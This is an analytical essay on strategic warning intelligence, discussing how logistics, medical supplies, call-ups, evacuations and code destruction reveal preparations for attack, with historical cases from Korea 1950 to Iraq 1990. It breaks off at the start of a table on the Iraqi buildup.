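The Cuban missile crisis included both kinds of preparation. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo, the US base in Cuba. Moving them would have reduced American losses in a war, but Kennedy plainly also wanted Moscow to know about it. Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, who draws on the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, this was one of three key reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just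 before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement on 26 October. The other two concerned a higher alert for American forces and a journalist's leak that the United States was about to intervene in Cuba, so it is hard to know how much the hospital report influenced him.

Secrecy strengthens the evidence of a planned attack only if the government expected the preparation to stay secret. A government that wants to look serious may prepare quietly in the hope that foreign spies will notice. A state that fears attack may also conceal its preparations, such as a hospital.

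The states most ready to fight often have the most to gain from concealment, which makes their preparations harder for analysts to detect. In the autumn of 1950, American officials looked for preparations that China would need to make for a war with the United States. According to Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009), they found no large numbers of troops south of the Yalu River, on the Korean side of the border, no air-raid preparations in Beijing, and no mobilisation of China's economy or manpower. Even in late November, the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea, when there were over 300,000. The soldiers had marched over mountain roads and camouflaged themselves by day. If aircraft appeared while they were moving, every man had to stop still, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed.

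China might have deterred the American advance by showing this army openly, but doing so would have given up surprise and exposed the army to air attack. Slantchev models the dilemma as a choice of demands. A strong state that makes a large demand reveals its strength, and its opponent arms. So it sometimes makes the modest demand of a weak state, accepting worse terms so that its enemy will be less prepared if war comes. Hidden preparations may therefore be better evidence of a coming attack than open ones, but analysts who find none should not take that as strong evidence of peace.

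### Objections to the premises

Rich states can afford to waste supplies, which makes it particularly hard to tell whether they are preparing to attack or bluffing. Slantchev cites Fearon's view that the financial cost of mobilising is rarely leaders' main concern in a crisis. A wealthy government may consider $10 million trivial compared with a concession from a rival. Wealth makes it less difficult to tell preparations for attack from an exercise, since even a generous defence budget has better uses than supplies that will spoil. An army's peacetime habits also matter, since a delivery of real blood means little if the army takes blood to every autumn exercise.

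Cautious commanders' preparations are harder to interpret, because they prepare for wars they don't expect. Leaving aside its training value, the hospital that costs 10 and is worth 40 in a war is worth setting up whenever the chance of fighting exceeds 25 per cent. If it were worth 200 in a war, any chance above 5 per cent would be enough. A prudent commander may therefore make the preparations an attacker needs most even when war is unlikely. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation that models mobilisation, likewise finds that mobilisation has value as a hedge in case deterrence fails. The second premise holds only in a weaker form: some preparations are worth their price only if fighting is reasonably likely. Such a preparation shows that a government takes the possibility of war seriously, but not that it has chosen war.

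An army can also rotate perishable stocks. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, but military hospitals can pass it to civilian ones before it spoils. If local hospitals use 200 units a week, a forward stock of 400 may cost the army little more than the transport, but most of a stock of 5,000 would spoil. Analysts should therefore compare the amount with normal local use before treating it as evidence of preparations for attack.

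Few preparations are strictly irreversible. A state can send reservists home and pack up a field hospital, but it can't recover the harvest the reservists missed or the money it spent moving the hospital. Such losses should deter a state that isn't going to fight. If they are small, the preparation is weak evidence of a planned attack, however dramatic it looks.

The third premise, that observers can see the preparations, is false whenever concealment works, as it did in Korea. Observers may also see a preparation and misjudge it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes how American intelligence passes through people in many roles before it reaches anyone with the authority to act, and any of them may misread it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that a state's leaders and its intelligence services tend to treat different indicators as credible.

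Experiments have produced mixed results on how people respond to costs they do notice. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands influenced the members' judgments of resolve. In an earlier game experiment that Quek describes, players with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but doing so did not change how often their opponents gave way.

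Another objection is that buying perishable supplies can give a government a reason to attack that it did not have before. Suppose a government would gain 25 from a war that costs 30, so it prefers peace. To support a threat, it spends 10 of the 30 in advance on supplies that will soon spoil. War would now cost only 20 more, so attacking is worthwhile until the supplies spoil and the cost returns to 30. An analyst who took the supplies as proof that the government had already decided to attack would be wrong, although the danger of an attack would be real.

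In Slantchev's model, two states in a dispute over territory can each mobilise enough to become willing to fight, but too little to make the other give way. The states that value the territory most may mobilise so heavily that their opponents concede it without a war. Those that value it least do not mobilise, and the attacks come from states in between. The largest buildup in such a crisis may therefore end without fighting.

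## Ammunition, medical supplies, bridges and logistics

An exercise has a planned end and no real enemy. Its organisers can calculate months ahead how much fuel the tanks will burn, and they expect few injuries. An attacker doesn't know how long the fighting will last, and must assume the other side will wound its soldiers and destroy the bridges in their path. Most material indicators come from this difference. Grabo notes that an indicator list usually has at least as many items on supply and transport as on any other topic. She thinks an analyst who could see all of an opponent's supply preparations would know fairly precisely both what the opponent could do and what it intended to do.

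A useful measure is *logistics depth*, the number of days of fighting that the forward supplies, transport, repair and medical units could sustain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a division in combat uses 500 tonnes of supplies a day. Dumps holding 1,500 tonnes would last it three days, and 10,000 tonnes would last twenty. The scarcest essential supply sets the limit, so a division with twenty days of shells but two days of fuel will soon stop moving. To replace what it uses from a main depot a day's round trip away, the division also needs 100 five-tonne lorries on the road every day. A division on exercise needs food and fuel too, but it fires far fewer shells and can go home if supplies run low.

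### Ammunition

A unit going into combat needs reserve stocks of ammunition, because heavy fighting can use up what it carries within days. In most exercises, soldiers fire blanks or a limited number of live rounds on a range. An ordinary exercise therefore doesn't explain why a whole division has live shells, or why lorries are bringing more to stockpiles in the woods behind it.

Observers rarely see units draw their basic loads, but they are more likely to notice the trains and lorries that fill forward dumps, or a depot that empties. According to Grabo, an empty depot near the border probably means the army is handing out supplies for combat, while several depots emptying suddenly far to the rear probably means it is equipping reserve or under-strength units. The latter is evidence of mobilisation and only indirectly of an attack.

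A large live-fire exercise may account for some of the shells issued to troops, and a government that fears an attack will also arm its forces. Analysts can compare the quantity with what the local ranges could use, and check whether the surplus returns to the depot when the exercise ends. Shells that are still in the field a week later are hard to attribute to training. However, they don't reliably indicate when an attack will come, because ammunition keeps for years and troops can wait months to use it, as Warsaw Pact forces did before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

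### Blood and field hospitals

Grabo suspects that medical support differs more between war and peace than any other kind of supply. An army in barracks mostly treats illness and training injuries. In battle it needs many more surgeons, field hospitals and evacuation vehicles, and different drugs as well as larger quantities. She adds that the need rises steeply even in armies that place little value on the lives of wounded private soldiers.

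Civilians are likely to notice some medical preparations. The army may call up their doctors, hospitals may run short of drugs, and blood collection may increase sharply. A state may also have to buy medicines abroad, as North Vietnam did with Chinese help early in the American involvement in the Vietnam War. The type of medicine sometimes suggests where an army is going. A sudden purchase of malaria drugs, for example, may mean that it is preparing to enter a region with malaria.

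Grabo concludes that some medical preparations appear to be unique to hostilities. She also reports that some analysts thought the subject had received too little attention. Her argument is persuasive, but it rests more on reasoning than on a record of successful warnings. North Vietnam, the one buyer she names, was already at war and preparing for a larger one.

Blood is the most perishable of these supplies. Blood banks separate most donations into components, which keep for very different times. Typical American limits are:

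| Component | Storage | Keeps for |
|---|---|---|
| Red cells | Refrigerated | Up to 42 days |
| Platelets | At room temperature, gently shaken | 5 to 7 days |
| Plasma | Frozen | About a year, but only about 5 days once thawed |

Donated red blood cells can be stored for about six weeks. If they take a week to reach a forward hospital, the hospital has five weeks to use them. To keep 5,000 units on hand, it must then receive about 1,000 a week, even if nobody is wounded. The deliveries require donors, testing laboratories and refrigerated lorries, and the hospital needs a reliable power supply. Observers therefore have several chances to detect a large stock, and the longer the army keeps it, the more chances they have.

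Blood components also differ in what they suggest about timing. An army has little reason to send platelets forward unless it expects to need them within days. Red cells suggest use within weeks, while frozen plasma could be stored for most of a year. Reports that mention only "blood", including those of Russian supplies near Ukraine in January 2022, could refer to any of these components.

A field hospital without blood is weaker evidence of a planned attack than one with it, because staff can practise on actors and dummies. A sudden appeal for donors may have another explanation, such as an earthquake or a rail accident, and a country that expects to be invaded will also prepare for casualties. Missing blood stocks do not rule out an attack, because armies can draw fresh blood from their own soldiers in an emergency, and an attacker that expects little resistance may not think it needs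 much.

### Fuel, transport and repair

An army can often move its fighting units to a border without the support units they would need to keep fighting. According to the CIA memorandum *Military Developments in the Soviet-Czech Confrontation* (2 August 1968), Soviet divisions relied for most of their supplies on the *front*, a command above several armies. Without the front's supply services, divisions could travel long distances but could not fight for more than a few days.

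Outside East Germany, these services barely existed in peacetime. Some units had only a skeleton staff, and the army had to create others entirely from reservists and civilian vehicles. It could also take over whole civilian transport organisations and run them much as before. An observer who saw only tank divisions near a border could therefore conclude that they were not yet ready for a long fight. It would be a substantial change if full supply columns appeared behind them.

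Tanks use fuel and break down in exercises too, so fuel lorries and mechanics are weak evidence of preparations for attack. Analysts need to know whether there are more of them than the exercise requires, and whether they have come from the civilian economy. According to Grabo, the shortages that most often accompany military requisitioning are of food (especially meat), fuel, transport and medical supplies. In 1950 there were several reports that Chinese troop movements to Manchuria had disrupted ordinary freight.

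Shortages can result from a poor harvest or a refinery fire as well as from mobilisation. Several shortages in the same region at the same time, alongside troop movements, are harder to attribute to such accidents. A rich country with full military depots, however, may mobilise a modest force without causing shortages that civilians notice. Grabo advises analysts to work out in advance which goods would run short first in a particular country.

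The amount of supplies an attacker needs also depends on the war it plans. A few days' supplies may be enough against a weak neighbour, so the lack of supply units behind Iraq's army in July 1990 was weak evidence that it would not attack.

### Bridges, rails and roads

Because defenders blow up bridges, an attacking army needs portable ones for the rivers on its route, and spares to replace those it loses. Armies also practise river crossings in peacetime, but this usually takes only a few sets of equipment at a training site. Bridging equipment is bulky and fairly easy to recognise, and it can show both that an attack is likely and where it will come. Grabo draws similar conclusions from landing craft, and from transport aircraft that stop their normal flights and gather near airborne troops.

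An army may bring up military bridges because of floods, or so that it can counterattack if it is invaded. It helps to compare the number of bridges with the rivers the army would have to cross in an attack. If four wide rivers lie between it and any worthwhile objective, and it has brought only enough bridging equipment to cross one, it may well be practising.

Grabo also looks for stocks along the main routes that would keep supplies moving under bombardment, such as rails, sleepers, bulldozers and emergency bridges. An exercise does not require these stocks, because the railway is not actually bombed. She writes that nations rarely, if ever, take such emergency steps when they expect a long peace. Railways keep some spare track for ordinary maintenance, so the amount matters here too.

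These stocks show that a government expects attacks on its transport routes, but not who will start the war. Grabo allows for this by making an exception when the other side is clearly about to strike first. The North Vietnamese, whom she considers skilled at building bypasses and spare bridges, were keeping their routes open under American air attack.

### Supplies and the timing of an attack

Logistical evidence is easy to miss during a large buildup, when analysts also receive more exciting reports of tank columns, fighter aircraft and political rumours. Grabo warns that the "little logistic fragments" sometimes get lost among these reports, although they might have confirmed that the army was preparing for combat and not just exercising or making an idle threat. For instance, a shortage of antibiotics in a provincial town can look purely economic to somebody who isn't also following tank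 movements.

Commanders hardly ever think they have enough supplies, according to Grabo, so an opponent may keep stockpiling after he has enough to attack. Some analysts have mistaken this for a bluff. Supplies usually take longer to build up than troops, so a pause after the divisions arrive may only mean that they are still waiting for supplies.

The Soviet buildup against Japan in 1945 shows how logistics can help analysts estimate when an attack will come. The Soviet Union had to bring most of its reinforcements across Siberia on a single railway. In October 1944 Stalin told his allies that he needed thirty more divisions in the Far East, and that moving them would take about three months after Germany's defeat. He also wanted two to three months of supplies there before fighting began, because even thirty-six trains a day couldn't supply sixty divisions in combat. According to Grabo,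 the Japanese estimated that the railway would have to concentrate on military shipments for at least 100 days before an attack.

The Washington Document Center's *Kwantung Army Intelligence Reports on the USSR* (1946) translates two June 1945 reports by the Japanese army in Manchuria. Spies, travellers, prisoners, intercepted radio signals and other sources indicated that 12 to 16 military trainloads had been travelling east each day since late April. Until then the trains had carried mostly air units, anti-aircraft guns, artillery and tanks. In May the Japanese strongly suspected that infantry divisions and supply lorries had begun to follow. They treated steel boats, collapsible boats and bridge girders as evidence of how the Soviet army planned to attack.

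The lorries were harder to interpret because they might have belonged to independent supply units or only filled gaps in the divisions' own equipment. The many vans and other special vehicles among them suggested the second explanation, but the Japanese wanted more evidence.

Shipments to the sector nearest Vladivostok also fell in June, but travellers reported that total traffic had hardly changed. The Japanese concluded that most of it was now going to the northern and western sectors. The main Soviet attack later came from the west, through Outer Mongolia. An observer watching only the sector nearest Vladivostok might have thought in June that the buildup was ending.

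At this stage the Japanese still thought that most of the activity near the border was manoeuvres, and they saw no sign there of an immediate plan to attack. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and rear service troops. The Japanese inferred that the combat units had all arrived, and correctly concluded that an attack was possible from 1 August, a week before it came.

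The inference worked because a railway with limited capacity has to carry some things before others. It gave the Japanese an earliest date for the attack but not the actual one. It would have been much less reliable in a region with dozens of railways and good roads, where troops and supplies can arrive together by different routes.

Grabo could recall no instance in her career when analysts could clearly tell that an attacker had finished its logistic preparations. Heavy supply movements usually continue after the attack begins, so their end does not mark readiness. In October 1969 the American warning committee forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. It repeated the forecast for eight weeks, adding in later weeks that the attack would come when the attackers had solved their supply problems. It then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to doubt it. The committee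 renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. Its analysts were right about the attack, and plausibly about the reason for the delay, but could not predict how long the delay would last.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began reforms, including greater freedom of speech, that alarmed Moscow. Soviet divisions moved towards the border in early May. Some of their units entered Czechoslovakia in June for an announced exercise.

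The CIA memorandum judges that this early activity was mainly a show of force, because the units were organised for peacetime and lacked the support for extended combat. Grabo adds that American intelligence had failed to detect a call-up of reservists who filled out the units in May, so the units were closer to war strength than analysts had realised. They still lacked the larger supply organisation, which the Soviet Union did not start to mobilise until July.

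On 23 July 1968 Moscow announced a large "rear services exercise" in the western Soviet Union, and a week later extended it to East Germany and Poland. Under this name the army recalled reservists, requisitioned civilian lorries and mobilised units from Latvia to Ukraine. Railway wagons reportedly began gathering in Poland around 23 July, and more Soviet troops began arriving there a few days later. By 30 July five armies were near Czechoslovakia, and Soviet air strength in the area had grown from 14 to 24 regiments.

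The cover story was partly true, since the Soviet army was mobilising its rear services. Grabo writes that American intelligence recognised the July mobilisation largely because the Soviet Union had announced it. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a later history of the crisis, reports that the supply exercise seemed the most ominous of the three that Moscow used to mask the buildup. Most American analysts still expected restraint.

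The requisitioned transport units carried supplies from the Soviet Union to forward bases before and after the invasion. For analysts who already thought an invasion likely, this was perhaps the most decisive evidence. Grabo sees "no conceivable need" for the supply buildup except an actual invasion, whereas the divisions around Czechoslovakia could also be explained as pressure on Dubček. There were signs of supply shortages afterwards, although the troops had met no active resistance, so the stocks were evidently not much larger than the operation required.

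Most of the invasion force's combat units were in place by about 1 August, and on 2 August the CIA memorandum concluded that the army could intervene if its political leaders wished. But the political news was improving. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders ended four days of talks on 1 August and signed a joint statement with their allies at Bratislava on 3 August. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia, and most members of the Soviet Politburo left Moscow on holiday between 7 and 9 August. Officials in Washington became less afraid of an invasion.

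Supplies kept moving forward, and Moscow did not announce the end of the rear services exercise until 10 August. *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, a US National Security Agency history in the Cryptologic Almanac, reports that the Warsaw Pact announced a communications exercise the same day. An air defence exercise followed from 11 to 20 August, and more troops arrived in Poland. An American satellite photographed airfields packed with aircraft and Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses, but nobody recovered its film until after the invasion.

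The force that invaded on the night of 20 August had about 20 divisions and 250,000 men.

Grabo argues that analysts were wrong to relax, because the danger was growing. The Soviet force was probably less ready on 1 August than they believed, and it became more ready as supplies arrived. Her point about readiness is convincing, and the supply buildup gave analysts a good reason to keep expecting a possible attack after the first quiet week.

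The CIA history partly defends the analysts. It dates the Soviet decision to invade to 18 August, so in early August there was no final decision for them to discover, and it notes that the agencies never withdrew their general warning. If that dating is correct, Grabo's claim about the supplies is too strong, because the supplies gave Moscow the option to invade if the political agreement failed. The supply buildup was excellent evidence against a routine exercise or an empty threat, but much weaker evidence that the leadership had already decided to invade.

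### The Abkhaz railway in 2008

Supply preparations can also begin with a single piece of infrastructure, such as a railway. In 2008 Russia had peacekeeping troops in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia on the Black Sea. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Deploys Railway Troops to Abkhazia*, Russia sent more than 1,000 additional soldiers with heavy weapons in late April and early May. On 31 May it sent a battalion of about 400 railway troops without Georgia's consent.

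By 30 July 2008, Russian railway troops in Abkhazia had repaired 54 kilometres of track between the regional capital, Sukhumi, and the coastal town of Ochamchire, on a line that had been out of use since the early 1990s. *Russian Railroad Troops Complete Mission in Abkhazia* (Felgenhauer, 2008) reports that their commander called the work "purely humanitarian". But Abkhaz officials said the line needed much more work before it would have any commercial use. Georgia's government accused Russia of preparing for possible military aggression, according to the Georgian news site Civil.ge.

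Felgenhauer agreed with the Georgian interpretation. He pointed out that the Russian army moves its heavy weapons by rail and keeps special troops to repair track for war. The restored line also ended about 35 kilometres from the boundary with Georgian-held territory, just beyond the range of Georgian artillery. On 31 July he warned that the coming weeks would be critical. War began a week later in South Ossetia, another breakaway region, and Russia soon opened a second front from Abkhazia.

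The railway proved useful, though not quite as he had expected. Lavrov (2010) writes in *The Tanks of August* that the first Russian reinforcements reached Abkhazia by sea and air. The landing ships had to unload on a beach because Ochamchire's harbour had silted up. On 10 August the main part of an airborne division began arriving by rail from Russia. By late that afternoon Russia had 9,000 soldiers and 350 armoured vehicles in Abkhazia, but almost no tanks. A later article, *Is Russia Preparing for a Second Major Assault on Georgia?*, says the repaired section of the railway helped Russia open the second front quickly.

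The repair was therefore good evidence that Russia wanted to be able to move forces towards Georgia quickly, but weaker evidence that it had decided to start a war. Russia would also have had a reason to repair the line if it expected Georgia to attack the breakaway regions. Georgia maintains that its own operation in South Ossetia, late on 7 August, was a response to a Russian invasion already under way. Civil.ge reports that an international fact-finding mission found insufficient evidence of a large-scale Russian incursion before 8 August.

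Repaired track lasts for years, so it is weaker evidence of when an attack will come than a delivery of platelets would be. Russia later restored another section of the Abkhaz railway in an area with very little trade. A later article raised the possibility that this meant a second assault on Georgia, but none followed.

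## Leave, call-ups, evacuations and wartime orders

Preparing for war also disrupts soldiers' family lives, reservists' jobs, and government routines such as the work of embassies. These preparations are hard to keep secret, because an order to cancel leave or call up reservists reaches thousands of people, and some of them will tell their relatives.

### Soldiers and reservists

Cancelling leave costs an army little money, but it makes soldiers and their families miss weddings and holidays. Ordinary exercises seldom require it, because the organisers know the dates months ahead and can plan leave around them. But armies also cancel leave for surprise inspections, floods and political unrest, so cancelled leave is weak evidence of a coming attack unless it covers most of the force and has no end date.

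Keeping conscripts past their discharge date is more disruptive. The conscripts lose months of work or study, and the army has to house them alongside the recruits who were due to replace them, but it keeps its best-trained soldiers. Organisers can schedule an exercise before the discharge date, so analysts who study China watch for a halt to discharges.

When an army calls up reservists, employers lose workers and the state has to pay and feed the recalled troops. Most armies recall some reservists for training, so it matters how many are recalled and for how long. Grabo contrasts alerting a few regiments, which is fairly cheap, with calling up half a million reservists for extended duty. She also advises analysts to read the country's military service law. If the law limits peacetime recalls to three months and the army keeps reservists longer, the government may have secretly passed wartime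 decrees.

### Families, embassies and codes

Families who leave a foreign post give up homes, schools and jobs, and their government pays for the flights. When diplomats leave too, the government loses contacts and reporting when it may need them most. A drill doesn't endanger families or embassies, so it gives a government no reason to move them.

An evacuation suggests that a government expects danger in a particular place, but it does not show who will cause it. The government may be planning an attack, may have learned of somebody else's plan, or may fear being attacked. Many of the governments that withdrew diplomats from Kyiv in early 2022 were not planning an attack.

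Embassies burn codes and secret papers so that a hostile government can't seize them. An embassy can no longer use the burned codes for secret messages, so staff can practise the procedure with worthless paper instead. However, embassies also burn old codes when new ones arrive, so analysts need to know whether the embassy has received replacements.

### Wartime headquarters and weapons

In peacetime many armies use administrative districts to manage barracks, recruitment and training. Before a war they form operational commands to direct the fighting. Staffing these commands takes officers away from their normal jobs, and peacetime administration suffers. An exercise may activate a few wartime headquarters for a week, but it seldom needs all of them.

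Political leaders bear the main risk of releasing nuclear or chemical weapons to military commanders, because an officer might use one without permission or the other side might notice and strike first. An exercise gains little from real warheads, since crews can practise with dummies. But an attacker that doesn't plan to use such weapons has no need to release them either, so the lack of a release is poor evidence that no attack is planned.

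A country can also raise the readiness of all its armed forces. American forces have five readiness levels, from DEFCON 5 in normal times to DEFCON 1, the highest. Armies often test parts of their alert plans, but Grabo thinks a major power would put all its forces on full alert only if it expected war.

### Grabo's list of offensive preparations

Grabo lists nine kinds of military activity that she says "can only be interpreted as preparations for offensive action":

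- changing from peacetime to wartime organisation, for example by turning administrative commands into operational ones
- activating wartime headquarters or alternate command posts on a wide scale
- releasing tightly held weapons to commanders, particularly chemical or nuclear ones
- laying mines in the approaches from the sea
- assigning interpreters or prisoner interrogation teams to front-line units
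- actively deceiving the other side, as opposed to tightening secrecy
- taking extraordinary security measures, such as evacuating military families or clearing people from the border
- greatly increasing reconnaissance, especially of likely first targets
- suddenly adopting extraordinary camouflage or other concealment

A country that expects an invasion has good reasons to take most of these steps, so her further claim that defence or precaution would never require them is too strong. Such a country may mine its coast to keep landing ships away, move families out of danger, and open alternate command posts in case bombs destroy the main ones. It will want to hide its aircraft, watch the enemy more closely, and have interpreters for the prisoners it expects to take. President Kennedy evacuated families from Guantanamo in 1962, and the United States did not attack Cuba.

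Her guidelines in the same chapter for telling offensive from defensive preparations are more convincing. She advises analysts to ask whether the forces near the border, particularly ground troops, exceed what the defence of the area could reasonably require. If they do, and they are still growing, measures such as extra air defences are probably precautions against retaliation for a planned attack. If no offensive force is gathering, the same measures are probably defensive. She also considers how urgently the measures are carried out. In 1950 China showed little concern with civil defence all summer, then greatly accelerated it shortly before intervening in Korea.

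This approach depends on judging how many troops a defender needs. A frightened government may want far more than an outsider thinks reasonable, and it may also plan to counterattack.

### Why both heavy training and a halt in training are indicators

Users of indicator lists are often puzzled to find both an unusually high level of training and a near halt in training on the same list. According to Grabo, the two belong to different periods.

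Heavy training may come weeks, months or years before an attack, because troops have to learn what they will do. The training may also reveal the target. For example, the North Vietnamese army used sand tables, which are models of terrain, to rehearse attacks on specific places in South Vietnam and Laos. But a government may train its troops hard only to have them ready if war comes.

Routine training usually halts in the last few weeks before an attack, or later still. In a genuine alert, an army stops this training and recalls units to their bases or sends them to wartime positions. Missile crews who would normally travel to a distant range stay where they might have to fight. Patrols often increase, but most other activity falls. An analyst who reports that "things look pretty quiet" may therefore be describing an army on alert. A fuel shortage or a holiday can also stop training, and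 a defender's alert will look much the same as an attacker's.

A genuine large exercise already under way is mildly reassuring, because the army has committed troops, fuel and lorries to it, often far from the border it would have to cross, and is temporarily less ready to fight. Analysts therefore need to check whether the troops are doing the announced training. In 1968 the deployments around Czechoslovakia that Moscow called exercises completely disrupted the Soviet army's normal summer training.

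### Japan's codes in December 1941

In early December 1941 Japan and the United States were still negotiating in Washington. American codebreakers could read telegrams that Japan sent using its main diplomatic cipher machine, which the Americans called Purple.

On 2 December Japan's foreign minister, Togo (1941), ordered the Washington embassy to burn most of its codes and destroy one of its code machines. The staff were to confirm this by wiring the word "haruna". In a similar order to Havana the same day, Togo told staff there not to arouse outsiders' suspicion and called the measures "preparatory to an emergency situation".

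The Japanese embassy destroyed its means of communication in stages. On 4 December the Japanese government (1941) told it to keep some of its keying material, which staff needed to set up a cipher, until the last moment. The next day Iguchi (1941), an embassy counsellor, reported that the codes had been destroyed and asked to delay destroying the cipher machine because negotiations were continuing. The US Navy translated his message on 6 December. That day *Memorandum for Colonel Holbrook*, by the army intelligence officer Perry (1941), recorded a reliable report that the embassy had burned its code book and ciphers the night before.

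On 7 December, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its government ordered the embassy to decipher a few last messages and then destroy the remaining machine.

The orders were strong evidence that Japan was not bluffing, because it had tried to keep them secret and so could not have meant them to frighten Washington. The Havana order also makes a purely local cause, such as a spy in the Washington embassy, unlikely. But Japan would also have had reason to burn its codes if it expected the United States to break off relations or attack first. The orders included no target or date, and even Iguchi, who had received the instructions, apparently thought the embassy would need the second machine for further talks.

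### The Soviet evacuation of October 1973

At the start of October 1973, large Egyptian and Syrian forces stood on Israel's borders. Egypt was supposedly holding an exercise. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, accepted this explanation and thought war unlikely.

The Soviet Union, which armed both Arab states, then began to fly its citizens' families home. According to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* of 6 October 1973, the flights from Egypt began on 3 October, and about 1,000 dependents had left by 5 October. Soviet transport aircraft were also flying to Syria.

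An exercise could not explain this, since a drill by the Suez Canal does not endanger families in Cairo. Three other explanations could:

- **An Arab attack.** Moscow knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel.
- **A quarrel.** The Soviet Union was falling out with its Arab partners. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had expelled some 20,000 Soviet advisers in July 1972.
- **An Israeli attack.** Moscow feared that Israel would strike first. Israel had shot down several Syrian aircraft in September.

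Soviet families were also leaving Syria that week, which a quarrel with Egypt would not explain. Fear of an Israeli attack explained the departures from both countries about as well as expectation of an Arab attack did. Israel's leaders knew they had not decided to attack, but they couldn't know what Moscow believed. According to minutes published by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had arrived. He thought the Arabs were afraid of Israel.

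Other evidence fitted that theory badly. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) describes reports on 1 October that Egyptian troops were bringing bridging equipment to the canal and clearing minefields along its approaches. A defender would normally want to keep those minefields.

In its bulletin, the CIA attributed the evacuation to fear of war and worsening relations with Egypt, and added that Moscow might be using the tension as an excuse to reduce its presence. The agency also noted that Egypt's exercise was more realistic than usual, with troop movements and more reservists. It still concluded that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, partly because war made little sense given Sadat's policies.

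On 5 October Zeira called the Soviet departures "the most problematic and serious" development, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, but he still did not expect an attack. When the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked at a meeting that morning about conversations on Egyptian lines that Israel had tapped, Zeira replied that they were "totally quiet". A former officer responsible for the listening devices says they had been on only for a technical check overnight, while Zeira says they ran for more than nine hours and picked up nothing important. The chief of staff believed they had been working all week. If the devices were off, the lack of intercepted conversations was not evidence that Egypt had no plans to attack.

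Historians disagree about how far the evacuation changed Dayan's mind. Ben-Zvi calls it the "last straw" that convinced Dayan on the evening of 4 October that Egypt would attack as well as Syria. Yigal Kipnis told Israel Hayom that Dayan believed until the last minute that Sadat would give diplomacy a chance first. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence kept to its estimate of a "low probability" of war through 5 October.

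At 4:45 that afternoon, military intelligence received a message that the Syrians had said they were expelling the Soviet experts because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel (quoted in Gross, 2020, *Declassified*). If the report was true, it ruled out both a quarrel and fear of an Israeli attack as reasons for the expulsion. Military intelligence held the message back for more than ten hours. Zeira later wrote that he did not remember ordering the delay, and suggested that the message had not seemed to add anything to the existing assessment.

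Before dawn on 6 October, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service reported a warning from a highly placed agent that the attack would come that day. According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (2023), the warning changed the estimate to near certainty and led the army to start calling up reserves. Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m.

In 1983, the families of Soviet diplomats suddenly left Beirut. JTA's *Israel Assessing Departure of Families of Soviet Diplomatic Personnel from Beirut* reports that this disturbed Israelis who remembered the 1973 evacuation. Soviet sources first blamed fighting between Lebanese factions, but a spokesman later said the families had gone on their summer holidays. Some observers suspected that Moscow was trying to frighten Lebanon out of signing an agreement with Israel. No war between Israel and Syria followed. Because the 1973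 evacuation was so well known, a later one could be used as a threat.

### The Gulf departures of June 2025

On 11 June 2025 the United States ordered nonessential staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad. AP (2025) reported that nonessential US staff and families in Bahrain and Kuwait, and US military families across the region, could leave if they wished. Israel attacked Iran two days later.

These measures caused fairly little disruption. The Baghdad embassy already had a limited staff, and most of the other departures were voluntary. A defence official told Al-Monitor (2025) that the decision on military families mainly affected Bahrain, the main post in the region where they were allowed to live. In *State Department orders departure of nonessential staff from Baghdad embassy* (Kingston, 2025), officials cited increased security risks but named no expected attacker.

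The departures also had a plausible diplomatic purpose. Saudi Gazette's *US pulls nonessential staff from Middle East posts amid rising tensions* (2025) linked them to stalled nuclear talks with Iran. Washington announced them openly, so Tehran could have read them as pressure to make concessions. They also fit an American attack, an Israeli attack that might provoke Iranian retaliation, or fear that Iran would strike first. Observers had good reason to think the risk of war had risen, but could not have identified Israel as the attacker from the departures alone.

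More staff left Iraq on 21 and 22 June, as the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. OSAC's *Security Alert* (2025), a notice from the State Department's security advisory council, described these departures as a continuation of the earlier ones. Israel and Iran had been at war for more than a week by then, so the embassy had enough reason to send people home whether or not it knew about the American strikes in advance.

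## Pressure or invasion: Iraq on the Kuwaiti border in July 1990

In the second half of July 1990, Iraq gathered about 100,000 soldiers near its border with Kuwait. American officials argued mainly about whether Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, would invade or only wanted to frighten Kuwait into concessions. The case therefore tests how well indicators can distinguish preparations for attack from a buildup meant to coerce, which is harder than distinguishing them from an exercise.

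Saddam had plausible reasons to threaten Kuwait. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) puts Iraq's debts after its eight-year war with Iran at about $80 billion. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait to cancel $8 billion of debt and grant it another $10 billion, and Kuwait refused. Kuwait was also pumping more oil than it had agreed to, which lowered the price of Iraq's oil. Iraq also accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field, which straddles the border, and claimed two Kuwaiti islands. Saddam might therefore have wanted money, a strip of territory or all of Kuwait.

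### The buildup day by day

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, later published a chronology of the crisis. It includes the "watch condition", a scale of concern from IV (a potential threat) to I (a "clear and immediate threat"). US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had put Iraq at level IV in April.

| Date | New evidence | Judgment or response |
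|---|---|---|
| 17 July | First unconfirmed reports of a buildup in southern Iraq | Kuwait puts its forces on full alert |
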